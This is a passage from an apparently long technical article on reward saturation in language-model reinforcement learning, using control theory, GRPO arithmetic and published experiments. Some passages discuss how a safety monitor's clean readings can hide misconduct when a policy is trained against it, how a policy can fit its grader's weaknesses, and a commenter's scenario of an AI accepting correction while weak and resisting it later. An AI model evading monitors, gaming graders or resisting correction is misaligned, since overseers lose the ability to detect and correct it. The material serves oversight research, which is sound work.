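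Ceilings are also hard to observe. If B is 1, a run needs nine times C_mid to reach 90% of its eventual gain. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears too late for most runs with limited compute to reach it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without a run long enough to approach it. In models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data for a good fit, the loss after pretraining predicted the ceiling. This supports treating the ceiling as partly a property of the model. Khatri and colleagues are more optimistic about early prediction. For their most stable recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

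### Telling the cases apart

| Part at its limit | What the training logs tend to show | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Scores near the maximum, many groups with no spread | Plant a known fault, or compare answers side by side |
| Update | Scores still differ, but many tokens are clipped or KL has stopped growing | Relax the clipping or reset the reference |
| Model | Scores stall below the maximum even with looser limits | Train a larger model with the same grader and settings |

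Training libraries log most of these quantities. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* records how often all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, along with the share of clipped tokens and the KL divergence. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide for image-model training, reward saturation or poorly chosen task difficulty is likely when the share of groups of answers with identical rewards stays above half. A fall in the average spread of rewards gives an earlier warning. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also counts tied pairs within each group, which can reveal a loss of resolution before whole groups tie.

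Each of these measurements can mislead by itself. Scores also tie when every answer in a group fails, so the tie count should be read with the average score. A high clipping rate may be harmless. The method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still trained more efficiently. A clipping rate of zero may mean only that clipping could not occur. By default, Hugging Face's trainer makes one update per batch, so ρ stays at 1 and nothing is clipped. It also sets the KL penalty to zero, so neither clipping nor the penalty can be the reason a run with those settings stalls.

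### Why a stuck reward and a stuck cost behave differently

Windup requires an accumulator and an error that persists while the reading is stuck. Gradient descent has an accumulator, because the parameters are a running sum of updates, but a saturated reward usually removes the error.

The gradient is the error that drives the optimizer, and in reward training it depends on differences between scores. If every answer receives 10 out of 10, every advantage is zero, the reward adds nothing to the sum, and the parameters stop moving, as they would at a true optimum. A reward stuck at its maximum usually produces a plateau, whereas a cruise controller's sum keeps growing on a steep hill because its error depends on the level of the reading. This is an inference from Hu and Lessard's equation, which they use to study how fast such methods converge.

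The policy can still change on a plateau if another term in the objective has a nonzero gradient. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) notes that the KL penalty still applies when clipping removes a token's contribution. The penalty also applies when scores are tied, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference.

A cost with an allowed limit behaves differently. Suppose a developer wants to keep the measured rate of unsafe actions, c, at or below a limit d. A common method charges the policy a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost, and adjusts the price after each step:

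λ′ = λ + η(c − d), with λ never below zero

Stooke and colleagues identify this rule for updating the penalty weight as integral control. At each step, the weight changes by η times the difference between the meter's reading and the limit, so a reading stuck above the limit keeps raising it. Suppose the meter's maximum is 1, the limit is 0.2 and η is 0.1. While the meter is stuck at 1, the weight rises by 0.08 per step, going from zero to 8 in 100 steps. If every output reads 1, the reading also gives the policy no gradient, so raising the weight doesn't help the policy find outputs with lower readings. If the reading later falls to 0.1, the weight drops by only 0.01 per step and takes 800 steps to return to zero.

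The outcome also depends on which end of the scale the meter is stuck at. If it reads 0 whatever the policy does, the penalty falls to zero and stays there. This avoids windup, but the policy is then not penalized for anything the meter misses.

An early training method for language models contains a similar accumulator. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sometimes adjusted the weight β of the KL penalty to hold the divergence at a target:

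e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β′ = β(1 + 0.1e)

The error is 0.2 whether the divergence is 20% above the target or ten times the target. While the error stays at 0.2, β grows by 2% per step and doubles about every 35 steps. Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller in log space, but it is integral action, like the cut-off rule of Chen and colleagues. The logarithm of β is the approximate running sum. Normally a larger β brings the divergence down and the growth stops. Windup would require something to keep the divergence high despite the rising penalty.

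### Related problems that are not saturation

Saturation can occur alone and do no harm. If a policy answers a simple arithmetic question correctly eight times and an exact checker gives each answer full marks, the identical scores are accurate. NVIDIA's team dropped prompts that the model always solved or always failed, because such prompts give no learning signal.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or optimizers aim at it. This can happen even when the score has no maximum. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer with a reward model whose scores had no upper limit, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Human labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, possibly because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The score could still rise, but it may have reflected that quick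 test more than the quality of the summary.

Vanishing gradients arise inside a network, when the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰) if the weights between them don't compensate. The early layers then barely learn, even if the grader's scores are far from their limits and rank every answer correctly. Changing the network design might help, but improving the grader would not.

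Benchmarks have ceilings too. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve that levels off near 95% to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Such a ceiling makes strong models hard to compare. But if developers use the test only to report results, it is outside the training loop and does not affect the updates.

### Alignment as feedback control

Several authors apply control theory to AI more broadly. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes human feedback in training as a closed-loop signal. Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, because many current safety methods give evidence only under particular conditions and lack general proofs.

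Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Some alignment theory assumes that developers must give the first system exactly the right values, because small errors would grow. Millidge compares this to aiming a rocket at Mars by launching it at a perfect angle. Real spacecraft measure and correct their course, so they tolerate errors at launch and don't need a perfect model of the flight. Similarly, developers would start with a reasonably aligned model, pause after each round of improvement, test for drift and correct it. Evaluations and tools for inspecting the network would be the sensors, and further training would be one of the actuators.

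Millidge adds that even a simple controller needs a dependable direction, so that turning up a dial labeled "go left" moves the system left. Saturation breaks this condition because turning the dial further at the limit does nothing.

One commenter on the post objected that developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. With such a measure, the commenter argued, they could train directly on it, and "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them". This is a serious problem for Millidge's proposal but a smaller one for the analysis of saturation, because developers can read the numbers that show whether a grader has run out of scale or a price is still rising. The objection does matter for blind spots, because deciding which hidden differences are important requires a standard outside the grader.

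Another objection was that nobody knows the AI equivalent of the rocket's physics, and that a small change to an AI system might cause a sudden large change in behavior. Perrier addresses uncertain dynamics with stochastic control, which can provide bounds that hold with high probability. The basic results on saturation don't require a model of the dynamics. Tied scores give no advantage regardless of the network's internal structure, and a constant positive error raises a multiplier regardless of what the policy does. However, predicting how far a system will overshoot, or proving that it will settle, does require knowledge of the dynamics.

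The most serious objection is that a policy in training, unlike a room with a thermometer, can adapt to how it is measured. One commenter described the worry that an AI system might have the wrong goals from the start, accept correction while it is weak, and resist once it is capable enough. In a milder version, the system has no such goals, but ordinary reward training still pushes the policy toward whatever its grader overrates. In either case, the grader's scores may stop being a fixed function of the quality they are meant to measure. A grader could pass every planted-fault test and still give top marks to outputs that training has fitted to the grader's weaknesses. The arithmetic of plateaus and windup would still describe the scores, but an engineer could no longer infer the policy's behavior from them.

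## What a grader or monitor at the end of its scale cannot report

Control theory defines exactly when a set of readings is enough to determine a system's state. The state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. For a cart on a frictionless track, the state is its position and velocity. Hautus (1995), in *Observability of Saturated Systems with an Offset*, calls a system observable if, for any two different states, some permitted input makes the readings differ at some moment. Anyone who knows the inputs can then work out the state from the readings, even if no sensor measures all of it.

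Sensors can work well and still not provide enough information to determine a system's state. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) describes a reactor whose operators know the rod levels and the power output. If these figures don't determine the temperature of the rods, the operators need another sensor.

Saturation can also make a system fail. Suppose the cart's position sensor is accurate between −1 and 1 metre and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. With position p, velocity v, push u and reading z,

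dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, z = sat(p)

Engineers call the cart a double integrator because its velocity is a running sum of the push and its position is a running sum of the velocity. The table shows four carts that start beyond the sensor's range.

| Start position (m) | Start velocity (m/s) | Reading with no push | Return to range under a steady inward push of 0.1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 forever | after 4.5 s, at 0.45 m/s |
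| 5 | 0 | 1 forever | after 8.9 s, at 0.89 m/s |
| 2 | 0.5 outward | 1 forever | after 11.7 s, at 0.67 m/s |
| 2 | 0.5 inward | 1 for 2 s, then falls | after 1.7 s, at 0.67 m/s |

The first three carts give identical readings forever unless they are pushed. The push brings every cart back into range, and its return time and speed together determine its starting position and velocity. A cart that returns after 4.5 seconds at 0.45 m/s gained all of that speed from the push, so it must have started at rest, 1 metre outside the range.

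*Observability of linear systems with saturated outputs* (Koplon, Sontag and Hautus, 1994) gives the conditions under which linear systems with saturated sensors are observable. Hautus extended the results to sensors whose range is not centered on the system's resting point. The results assume that the system would be observable if its sensors had no limits. Such a system stays observable despite saturation if the controller can apply inputs of any size.

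With no control input and a centered sensor, the system is observable only if none of its motions stays constant or grows without changing sign. A swing meets this condition because each oscillation carries it back through the sensor's range, but the cart does not because it can stay still outside that range.

If the controller can apply only small inputs, the cart passes, but a system dominated by steady exponential growth fails. In dx/dt = 0.1x + u, with u between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the output back down once it exceeds 10, as in the earlier unstable example. A sensor that stops at 1 therefore reads 1 forever, whether the output starts at 12 or 15.

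An off-center sensor adds another condition. If a stable system comes to rest at 1.5 and the sensor reads no higher than 1, the permitted inputs must be able to lower the output by more than 0.5. Similarly, if a policy ordinarily gets full marks on a prompt, changing its answers provides information only if the change is large enough to lower the mark.

### Steering a reading back into range

A system is observable if its state can be worked out from the sensor's readings, given suitable inputs. A controller must also find those inputs while it knows only which limit the sensor has reached. *Linear systems with sign-observations* (Koplon and Sontag, 1993) studies the extreme case, where sensors give only the sign of each output, which is comparable to pass/fail grading.

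Kreisselmeier (1996), in *Stabilization of linear systems in the presence of output measurement saturation*, solved the problem for linear systems with one input and one sensor, provided that they are observable and that the input can steer the whole state. Hilhorst (2011), in *Stabilisation of Linear Time-Invariant Systems subject to Output Saturation*, explains the method step by step. The controller divides time into intervals of length T. While the reading stays at its limit, the controller pushes the output back toward the sensor's range and multiplies the push after each interval by

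α = e^(2T‖A‖)

where ‖A‖ is a measure of how fast the system can change by itself. For the cart, ‖A‖ is 1, so with one-second intervals the push grows about 7.4-fold each second. The push eventually outgrows any instability in the system, and the output passes back through the sensor's range. In theory, exact readings over even a tiny stretch of time are enough to calculate the state. The controller then drives the state to zero within one more interval.

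*Stabilization of Multiple-Input Multiple-Output Linear Systems With Saturated Outputs* (Grip, Saberi and Wang, 2010) extended this result to systems with several sensors by driving the outputs back into range one at a time. *An efficient approach to stabilization for linear systems subject to output saturation* (Xie and Liu, 2023) brings several outputs back into range at the same time.

The method depends heavily on continuous, exact readings. Hilhorst simulated it on the double integrator, starting from a position and velocity of 5, with 10,000 sensor readings per interval. The output crossed the sensor's range so fast that no reading fell within it, and the push and the output both grew without limit. In another run, the first two readings were within range, but the system still diverged, probably because the calculation amplified small numerical errors. Measurement noise causes the same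 difficulty, since the controller infers the whole state from a very short stretch of data. Hilhorst therefore designed a gentler controller that works with sampled readings and tolerates some noise, but it applies only to stable systems.

### Applying the conditions to a policy in training

These results require a system that would be observable without the limit, a known model of its dynamics, an input strong enough to bring the output back within range, and precise readings. Applying them to AI training is an inference, because the theorems cover linear systems and neural networks are nonlinear.

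Some grading failures don't meet the requirement that the underlying system be observable. Boyacıoğlu, Schwarze and colleagues (2022) prove in *Neural-Inspired Measurement Observability* that applying a function to the output of an unobservable system cannot make the system observable. The restaurant notice is a similar case. As with the reactor, the remedy was a different measurement, which for the notice was a side-by-side comparison.

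Nobody has a model of training dynamics accurate enough for Kreisselmeier's calculation. Developers can't predict from an equation how an update will change a policy's answers to every prompt. Grip, Saberi and colleagues (2010) warn in *Semiglobal Stabilization of Sandwich Systems by Dynamic Output Feedback* that even in linear systems, a disturbance or modeling error can make the state estimate in a related scheme drift further and further from the truth.

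Developers can move a score off its limit by restoring an earlier version of the policy or, as Han and colleagues did, by planting faults in its answers. However, a planted fault usually doesn't have a known size, as the push on the cart does. If one answer keeps full marks after a fault is planted and another loses them, the first may have been further above the threshold, or the grader may have missed the fault. The optimizer can't move scores off the limit during ordinary training because it pushes them toward the maximum, whereas Kreisselmeier's controller pushes readings away from the limit.

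A saturated grader may also be hard to notice. Grip and colleagues study a saturated signal that passes through a second system before anyone measures it, so the controller has no direct measurement of whether the signal is at its limit. Their detector compares the final output over a short interval with the output expected if the signal were stuck at the top, stuck at the bottom, or moving freely. A training reward that combines several graders creates a similar problem, since the total can keep changing while one grader is stuck. Saturation is easier to detect in this case, because developers can log each grader's score separately.

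### Why a sensor's excess is harder to correct

Back-calculation works because the controller can calculate how far its command exceeds the actuator's limit. It can't calculate from a saturated sensor's reading how far the true value exceeds the sensor's limit. The cart's sensor, for example, reads 1 whether the cart is at 1.1 metres or 1,000.

*Preliminary Results about Anti-Windup Strategy* (Tarbouriech and Garcia, 2005) designs a controller for a plant with limits on both its actuator and its sensor. The controller feeds back the measured excess for the actuator, but only an observer's estimate of the excess for the sensor, so the sensor correction depends on how well the observer's model fits the plant.

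In their example, the two corrections together enlarged the region of starting states with proven stability by 72% in scale. The gain on the measured excess was 0.27, while the gain on the estimated excess was only 0.0015. However, the example is a weak test of the sensor correction. The plant is dx/dt = 0.1x + v, with v between −0.5 and 0.5, and the sensor saturates at 5. Beyond 5, the actuator is too weak to bring the plant back, so correcting for the sensor can help little.

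Turner and Tarbouriech (2010) say in *Anti-windup compensation for systems with sensor saturation* that engineers have no agreed way to connect an anti-windup scheme to a saturated sensor, though they do have one for an actuator. Sofrony and Turner, in *Coprime factor anti-windup for systems with sensor saturation*, use an arrangement that resembles fault detection more than traditional anti-windup.

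The same asymmetry exists in reward training. PPO and GRPO calculate a probability ratio before clipping it, so the software can log how much was clipped. But when a language model grades an answer 10 out of 10, there is no higher score to recover. If the developer capped a raw score, however, the software still has that score, so the saturation is reversible.

### Saturated rubric scores

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured such a case. A judge model considered whether an answer satisfied each criterion in a rubric and gave the raw score

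D = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A common method converts D to the probability of Yes with a sigmoid and averages the results over the criteria. Fan and colleagues counted a converted score as saturated if it was above 0.98 or below 0.02, which happens when D is above about 3.9 or below about -3.9. The unsaturated range is therefore less than 8 points wide. Depending on the judge and data set, 56.65% to 94.09% of the scores were saturated. The highest share came from Mistral-7B on the PointRubric data set, where satisfied criteria scored on average about 22 raw points more than unsatisfied ones.

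As a result, the total was close to a simple count of Yes judgments, and the judge's degree of confidence hardly affected it. When the better answer received fewer Yes judgments than the worse one, the converted scores ranked the pair correctly in 0% to 15.19% of cases.

Fan and colleagues propose a clipping method that sets separate limits for each group of answers to a prompt. It pools and sorts the group's raw scores across all answers and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median. The two medians become the limits, and any score outside them moves to the nearer one.

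Suppose answer A has raw scores of 3, 5, 8 and −9 on four criteria, and answer B has 22, −2, −5 and −6. A satisfies three criteria and B only one, but B has the higher raw total, 9 to 7, because of its single score of 22. The eight scores form a low cluster (−9, −6, −5 and −2) with a median of −5.5 and a high cluster (3, 5, 8 and 22) with a median of 6.5. Clipping the scores to the range between these medians changes the totals to 9 for A and −6 for B.

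With this method, the share of reversed pairs in the right order rose to between 19.15% and 36.29%. The table gives the percentage of groups in which each method ranked every answer correctly.

| Judge | Data set | Raw scores | Sigmoid | Group clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.3 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.9 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
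| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 36.1 | 42.1 |

Saturation alone reduced ranking accuracy surprisingly little here. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the sigmoid pushed 94% of scores close to an endpoint but ranked only 0.7 percentage points fewer groups correctly than the raw scores did. Fan and colleagues also stretched the sigmoid so that fewer scores saturated. Its accuracy then approached that of the raw scores but stayed below that of group clipping. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from limiting extreme scores. Group clipping puts about half of all scores at its limits, as expected when the limits are medians.

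Fan and colleagues then used each method as the reward for training Mistral-7B on writing tasks. Before this training, the model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a writing test with a scale of 10 to 100. Training raised the score to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the sigmoid and 52.2 with group clipping, averaged over three runs each. A heavily bounded reward worked better than an unbounded one in this experiment, which covered only one policy model and one kind of task.

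The method has two limitations that matter for blind spots. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores don't show which criteria an answer truly satisfies, so no way of combining the scores can guarantee a correct ranking. The clipping limits also change with each group, which suits GRPO, but a monitor that must detect misconduct in a single case needs a fixed standard.

### The blind-spot argument

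The argument that saturation creates harmful blind spots has three premises:

1. The score is constant on some set of outputs.
2. Something that matters varies within that set.
3. The policy can move within the set.

If all three hold, the policy can change in a way that matters without changing its score. The score would not reveal or discourage such a change, but whether it happens depends on other influences in training.

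Many scores are only nearly constant, which is the best objection to the claim of a constant score. Boyacıoğlu and colleagues show that a smooth limit preserves observability wherever its slope is not zero. Their example is the double integrator with a sensor that follows tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that never becomes completely flat. Their measure of how well the readings separate nearby states falls with the square of the slope. At position 3 the slope is about 0.01, so the measure is about 0.0001 of its value at the center. They add that states become indistinguishable once the slope is practically zero.

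Repeated grading can recover a small difference, but it can take hundreds of gradings. In the earlier sigmoid grader example, the gain is 0.0016 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so separating the averages of two answers by two standard errors takes about 310 gradings of each. Even that works only if the errors are independent, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. Repeated grading also can't recover a difference if the grader gives only whole marks and always gives 10.

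A developer can dispute the claim that something important varies among outputs with full marks, because full marks may simply mean success, as with the eight correct arithmetic answers. Hautus proves a related result: a system is observable exactly when at most one state keeps its reading saturated under every permitted input. If only one state can produce the stuck reading, the reading identifies it. Some plateaus contain serious errors, as in the restaurant notice, but developers can't tell how common these errors are from a high share of full marks, so they need to check a sample of top-scoring outputs by another method.

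A stronger objection to the claim that the policy can move is that, in the ideal case, outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had before training, so the policy wouldn't drift toward the bad ones.

However, training can do harm without changing the relative odds of the outputs that receive full marks. Suppose that before training, 10% of a policy's outputs are good and receive full marks, 5% have a hidden flaw and also receive full marks, and 85% receive low marks. If training moves nearly all the probability to outputs with full marks and preserves their relative odds, about 67% of outputs will be good and the flawed share will rise from 5% to about 33%. In practice, training can also change these odds, since updates for other prompts and other parts of the reward change the same parameters.

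### Clean readings from a monitor

For a monitor, the important limit is usually the lower one, where a case shows no sign of misconduct. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a case is bad anyway:

P(bad | clean) = P(clean | bad) · P(bad) / P(clean)

Suppose 1% of cases are bad, and the monitor gives a clean reading to 98% of good cases and 40% of bad ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 97,020 good ones and 400 bad ones get a clean reading. A case with a clean reading therefore has about a 0.4% chance of being bad, down from 1%.

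Now suppose the monitor rates 95% of bad cases as clean. The clean cases then include 950 bad ones, and the probability that a clean case is bad is about 0.97%, almost the same as before checking the monitor. Clean readings still look reassuring because misconduct was rare to begin with.

These monitors have nearly the same overall share of clean readings, at 97.4% for the one that catches 60% of bad cases and 98.0% for the one that catches 5%. Investigating the flagged cases is more informative. Of the better monitor's 2,580 flagged cases, 600 (23%) are bad, compared with 50 of 2,030 (2.5%) for the worse one.

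A drop in confirmed cases can mean that behavior has improved or that the monitor has gotten worse. If only 83 of the 100,000 cases were bad, the better monitor would flag about 50 of them and miss 33. The worse monitor also flags 50 bad cases, but out of 1,000, so it misses 950. Training a policy against a monitor can move cases to the clean end of the monitor's scale without removing the behavior, so fewer flags during such training are weak evidence of improvement.

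To tell these situations apart, developers need cases they know from another source to be bad. The share of those cases that the monitor marks clean estimates P(clean | bad), provided they resemble the bad cases the policy now produces. A second monitor also helps to the extent that it misses different cases. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, two clean readings would reduce the probability that a case is bad from 1% to about 0.17%. If it always gave the same reading as the first, the probability would stay at 0.4%, the same as after one clean reading.

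## What learning does when the scores stop differing

A monitor stuck at one reading only leaves developers uninformed, but a stuck grader also affects learning, because the optimizer uses differences between scores to change the policy. Exactly equal scores add nothing to the update, while the effect of tiny differences depends on how the algorithm scales them.

### From scores to updates

Most reward training builds on the policy gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, write one update as

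change in θ = η · average over sampled outputs y of [A(y) · ∇ log π(y)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, η for the step size, π(y) for the probability of output y, and A(y) for its advantage. The gradient ∇ log π(y) points in the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of y fastest. The advantage sets the sign and size of the movement along that direction, so an output with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update.

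GRPO computes the advantage of answer i from the scores in its group:

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + c)

where r_i is the answer's score, m is the group's mean, s is its standard deviation, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The table applies this formula to four groups of eight answers, ignoring c.

| Group of eight | Mean m | Spread s | GRPO advantages | Advantages without division |
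|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven correct, one wrong | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |
| Four correct, four wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Four with raw score 7, four with raw score 6, after a sigmoid | 0.9983 | 0.0008 | +1 and −1 | +0.0008 and −0.0008 |

When all eight answers are correct, the group has no influence on the policy, however much the answers differ in other ways. If one answer is wrong, it gets −2.65, the most extreme advantage possible in a group of eight. (Some software computes the spread by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives the wrong answer −2.47 and each correct answer +0.35.) If a policy succeeds 99% of the time and its answers are independent, about 92% of groups are all correct and 7.5% contain a single failure, so nearly all the learning comes from those rare failures.

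In the last group, the sigmoid shrinks a gap of one raw point to 0.0016, but the advantages are as large as they would be for scores of 0 and 1. The constant c makes little difference unless it is comparable to the spread. With c = 0.0001, the advantages would still be about ±0.89.

### What the division does to noise

This rescaling can be useful because dividing by the spread undoes most of the sigmoid's compression. If the grader's noise enters before the sigmoid, the sigmoid shrinks the signal and the noise together and the division restores both, so their ratio stays about the same.

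Noise added after the sigmoid, which might come from rounding or another component of the reward, is more harmful. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and, for simplicity, can push a score slightly above 1. In a group split between raw scores of 0 and 1, the real difference in quality accounts for about 99% of the variance in the final scores. In a group split between 6 and 7, it accounts for about 0.6%, and a better answer outscores a worse one only 54% of the time. GRPO makes the advantages equally large in both cases, so near saturation it turns grader noise into full-sized updates.

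Pass/fail graders have a similar problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones. When a policy still makes mistakes, random errors of this kind mostly weaken the signal. By a formula in the survey, the average signal before division would be 89.6% of full strength. When the policy answers everything correctly, any update is based entirely on grading errors. If the rejections were independent, about 58% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one and produce such an update. The real share would be lower, because rejections tend to cluster on the same prompts.

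The effect of these updates depends on what triggers the rejections. Random rejections push the policy in no consistent direction, but a checker that always rejects a certain notation trains the policy to avoid it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. The nearly saturated group then has advantages about 640 times smaller than a group split between 0 and 1. This keeps both noise and real differences small. Adam, a common optimizer, can partly cancel this effect because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If almost every group is close to saturation, the gradients stay small and Adam scales the steps back up. Removing the division should therefore protect best against noise when a batch mixes saturated groups with others, although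 this is an inference from the formulas.

### What still moves the policy

When all the answers within each group get exactly the same score, the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference. If the reference makes more mistakes than the policy, some answers eventually fail, the scores differ again, and the reward counteracts further movement toward the reference. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi et al., 2026) adopts the result from earlier theory that the average reward settles between the reference's level and the maximum.

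Some developers add a term for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy, a sum over the possible next tokens, is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. An entropy bonus still acts on a plateau, making the policy more random until the scores begin to fall. An entropy penalty would shift probability toward the tokens that are already most likely.

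Momentum also keeps updating the weights briefly after the reward signal disappears. If the optimizer carries 90% of each step into the next and all gradients become zero, the remaining steps add up to nine times the last step before that.

Suppose a developer subtracts 0.00001 points per token to discourage long answers. This penalty is negligible while answers differ in correctness, but it determines the whole update once they are all correct. For example, if four correct answers have 500 tokens and four have 600, their scores differ by only 0.001, but GRPO's normalization gives the shorter answers +1 and the longer ones −1.

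The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, which weakens the correction of long wrong answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. The division has no effect in a tied group, where every advantage is zero.

Clipping, the limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability, also has no effect when advantages are zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability ends at 60% if it started at 50%, but at 1.2% if it started at 1%. This asymmetry could favor what the policy already does, even when positive and negative advantages are equally common. If each batch produces only one update, nothing is clipped and the asymmetry doesn't arise.

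Unbiased sampling noise can still move a policy. If each step points in a random direction, the average displacement over many training runs is zero, but a single run's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 steps typically take it about ten times as far as one.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far a policy moves when its scores carry no information. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, and scored each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it was right. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Grading answers correctly raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched known wrong labels raised it by 24.1.

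Much of the improvement came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

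In one variation on the coin flip, every answer scored 0, and the model did not change, as the formula for tied groups predicts. In another, each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 1, and accuracy still rose substantially. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used groups of 16 when they repeated the experiment with Shao and colleagues' settings. At that group size, only about 1.6% of groups would contain any reward, and a lone rewarded answer would get an advantage of +3.87. This second setup resembles a saturated grader that gives almost every answer full marks and makes an occasional random error, except that the rare score is high instead of low.

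Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues turned off clipping in three ways, and the reliable gain disappeared, although some unclipped runs improved by chance. Their revised paper presents clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case.

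They propose instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They define damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose compared with perfect grading, before dividing by the spread. With n correct answers in a group of G, the expected damage is

n(G − n)/G

Compared with perfect grading, random rewards cost correct answers an average total advantage of 2 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.875 when seven are. This loss equals the total advantage that perfect grading would have given them, so their average advantage under random rewards is zero. The formula for the loss can help explain why strong models train more steadily, but it can't by itself explain why their accuracy rises.

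The results also depend heavily on the model and the test. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Chen and colleagues saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then fell sharply when the gradients exploded. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fluctuated without improving much when trained on harder problems.

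Some of the gain may come from memorized test problems. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had been exposed to MATH-500 material before the experiment. They argue that this can't explain the whole gain, but they also report signs of such exposure in the Llama model's base and teacher. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains in Qwen models to changes in particular layers that switch the network from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

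The starting accuracy is also questionable. The same researchers report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training improves reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. A gain of 21.4 points from random rewards is therefore weak evidence of new ability, and better evidence that uninformative scores can shift some policies substantially toward behavior that was already likely. The experiments don't establish whether clipping, sampling noise or some interaction between them causes the shift.

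### Training on problems the model already solves

Coin flips give almost every group some spread, but in ordinary training on easy problems the spread disappears. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Too Correct to Learn*, using two Qwen3 models and only the MATH training problems. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 82.5% of the MATH test problems before training. The grader compared final answers and gave 1 or 0, so most of the saturation reflected real success.

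With plain GRPO, the model's entropy stayed between about 0.20 and 0.25, and its answers leveled off at around 1,200 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME25, a much harder set of competition problems from 2025, rose only from 21.5% to 26.6%. Liang and colleagues describe this as a collapse into uniform solutions, in which the model repeats a few safe methods on easy problems and stops exploring others that might work on harder ones.

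Their remedy, Constrained Uniform Top-K Sampling (CUTS), changes how the model generates eight of the 16 answers in each training group. After the first five tokens, it takes the five most likely next tokens, removes any with a probability below 3%, and chooses among the rest with equal probability. If the five have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%, the first three remain and each gets a one-third chance. The model generates the other eight answers normally, and GRPO computes the advantages over all 16.

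The variance of the combined group is

s² = ½(s₁² + s₂²) + ¼(m₁ − m₂)²

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and spread of the normal answers, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the CUTS answers. Suppose all eight normal answers are correct and two of the CUTS answers fail. The combined spread is 0.331, so each correct answer gets +0.38 and each failure gets −2.65. The signal has returned because CUTS produced mistakes.

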